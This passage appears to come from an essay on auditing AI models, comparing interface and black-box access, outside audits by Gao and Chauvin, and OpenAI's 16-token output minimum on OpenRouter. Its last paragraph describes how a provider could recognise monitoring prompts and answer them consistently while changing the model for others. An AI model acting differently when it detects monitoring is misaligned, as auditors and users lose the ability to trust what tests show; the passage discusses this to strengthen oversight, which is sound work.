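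Companies worry that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already let customers train the model further without receiving its weights. Auditors could also work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

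*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box access, which it considers the minimum for any audit. Querying a system provides direct evidence of how it behaves in practice, works whatever the internal design, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. This is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, since a minimum need not be sufficient.

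The best argument for outside audits is that they don't require the company's cooperation. Gao and colleagues needed no help from the providers they tested, and Chauvin and colleagues recorded shifts in token probabilities that the companies they asked did not explain.

Companies can still restrict what outsiders measure. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. This made one-token tests of those models impossible there. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise monitoring prompts and answer them consistently while changing the model for other users. By contrast, a processor on a tester's desk normally changes only when the tester installs an update.
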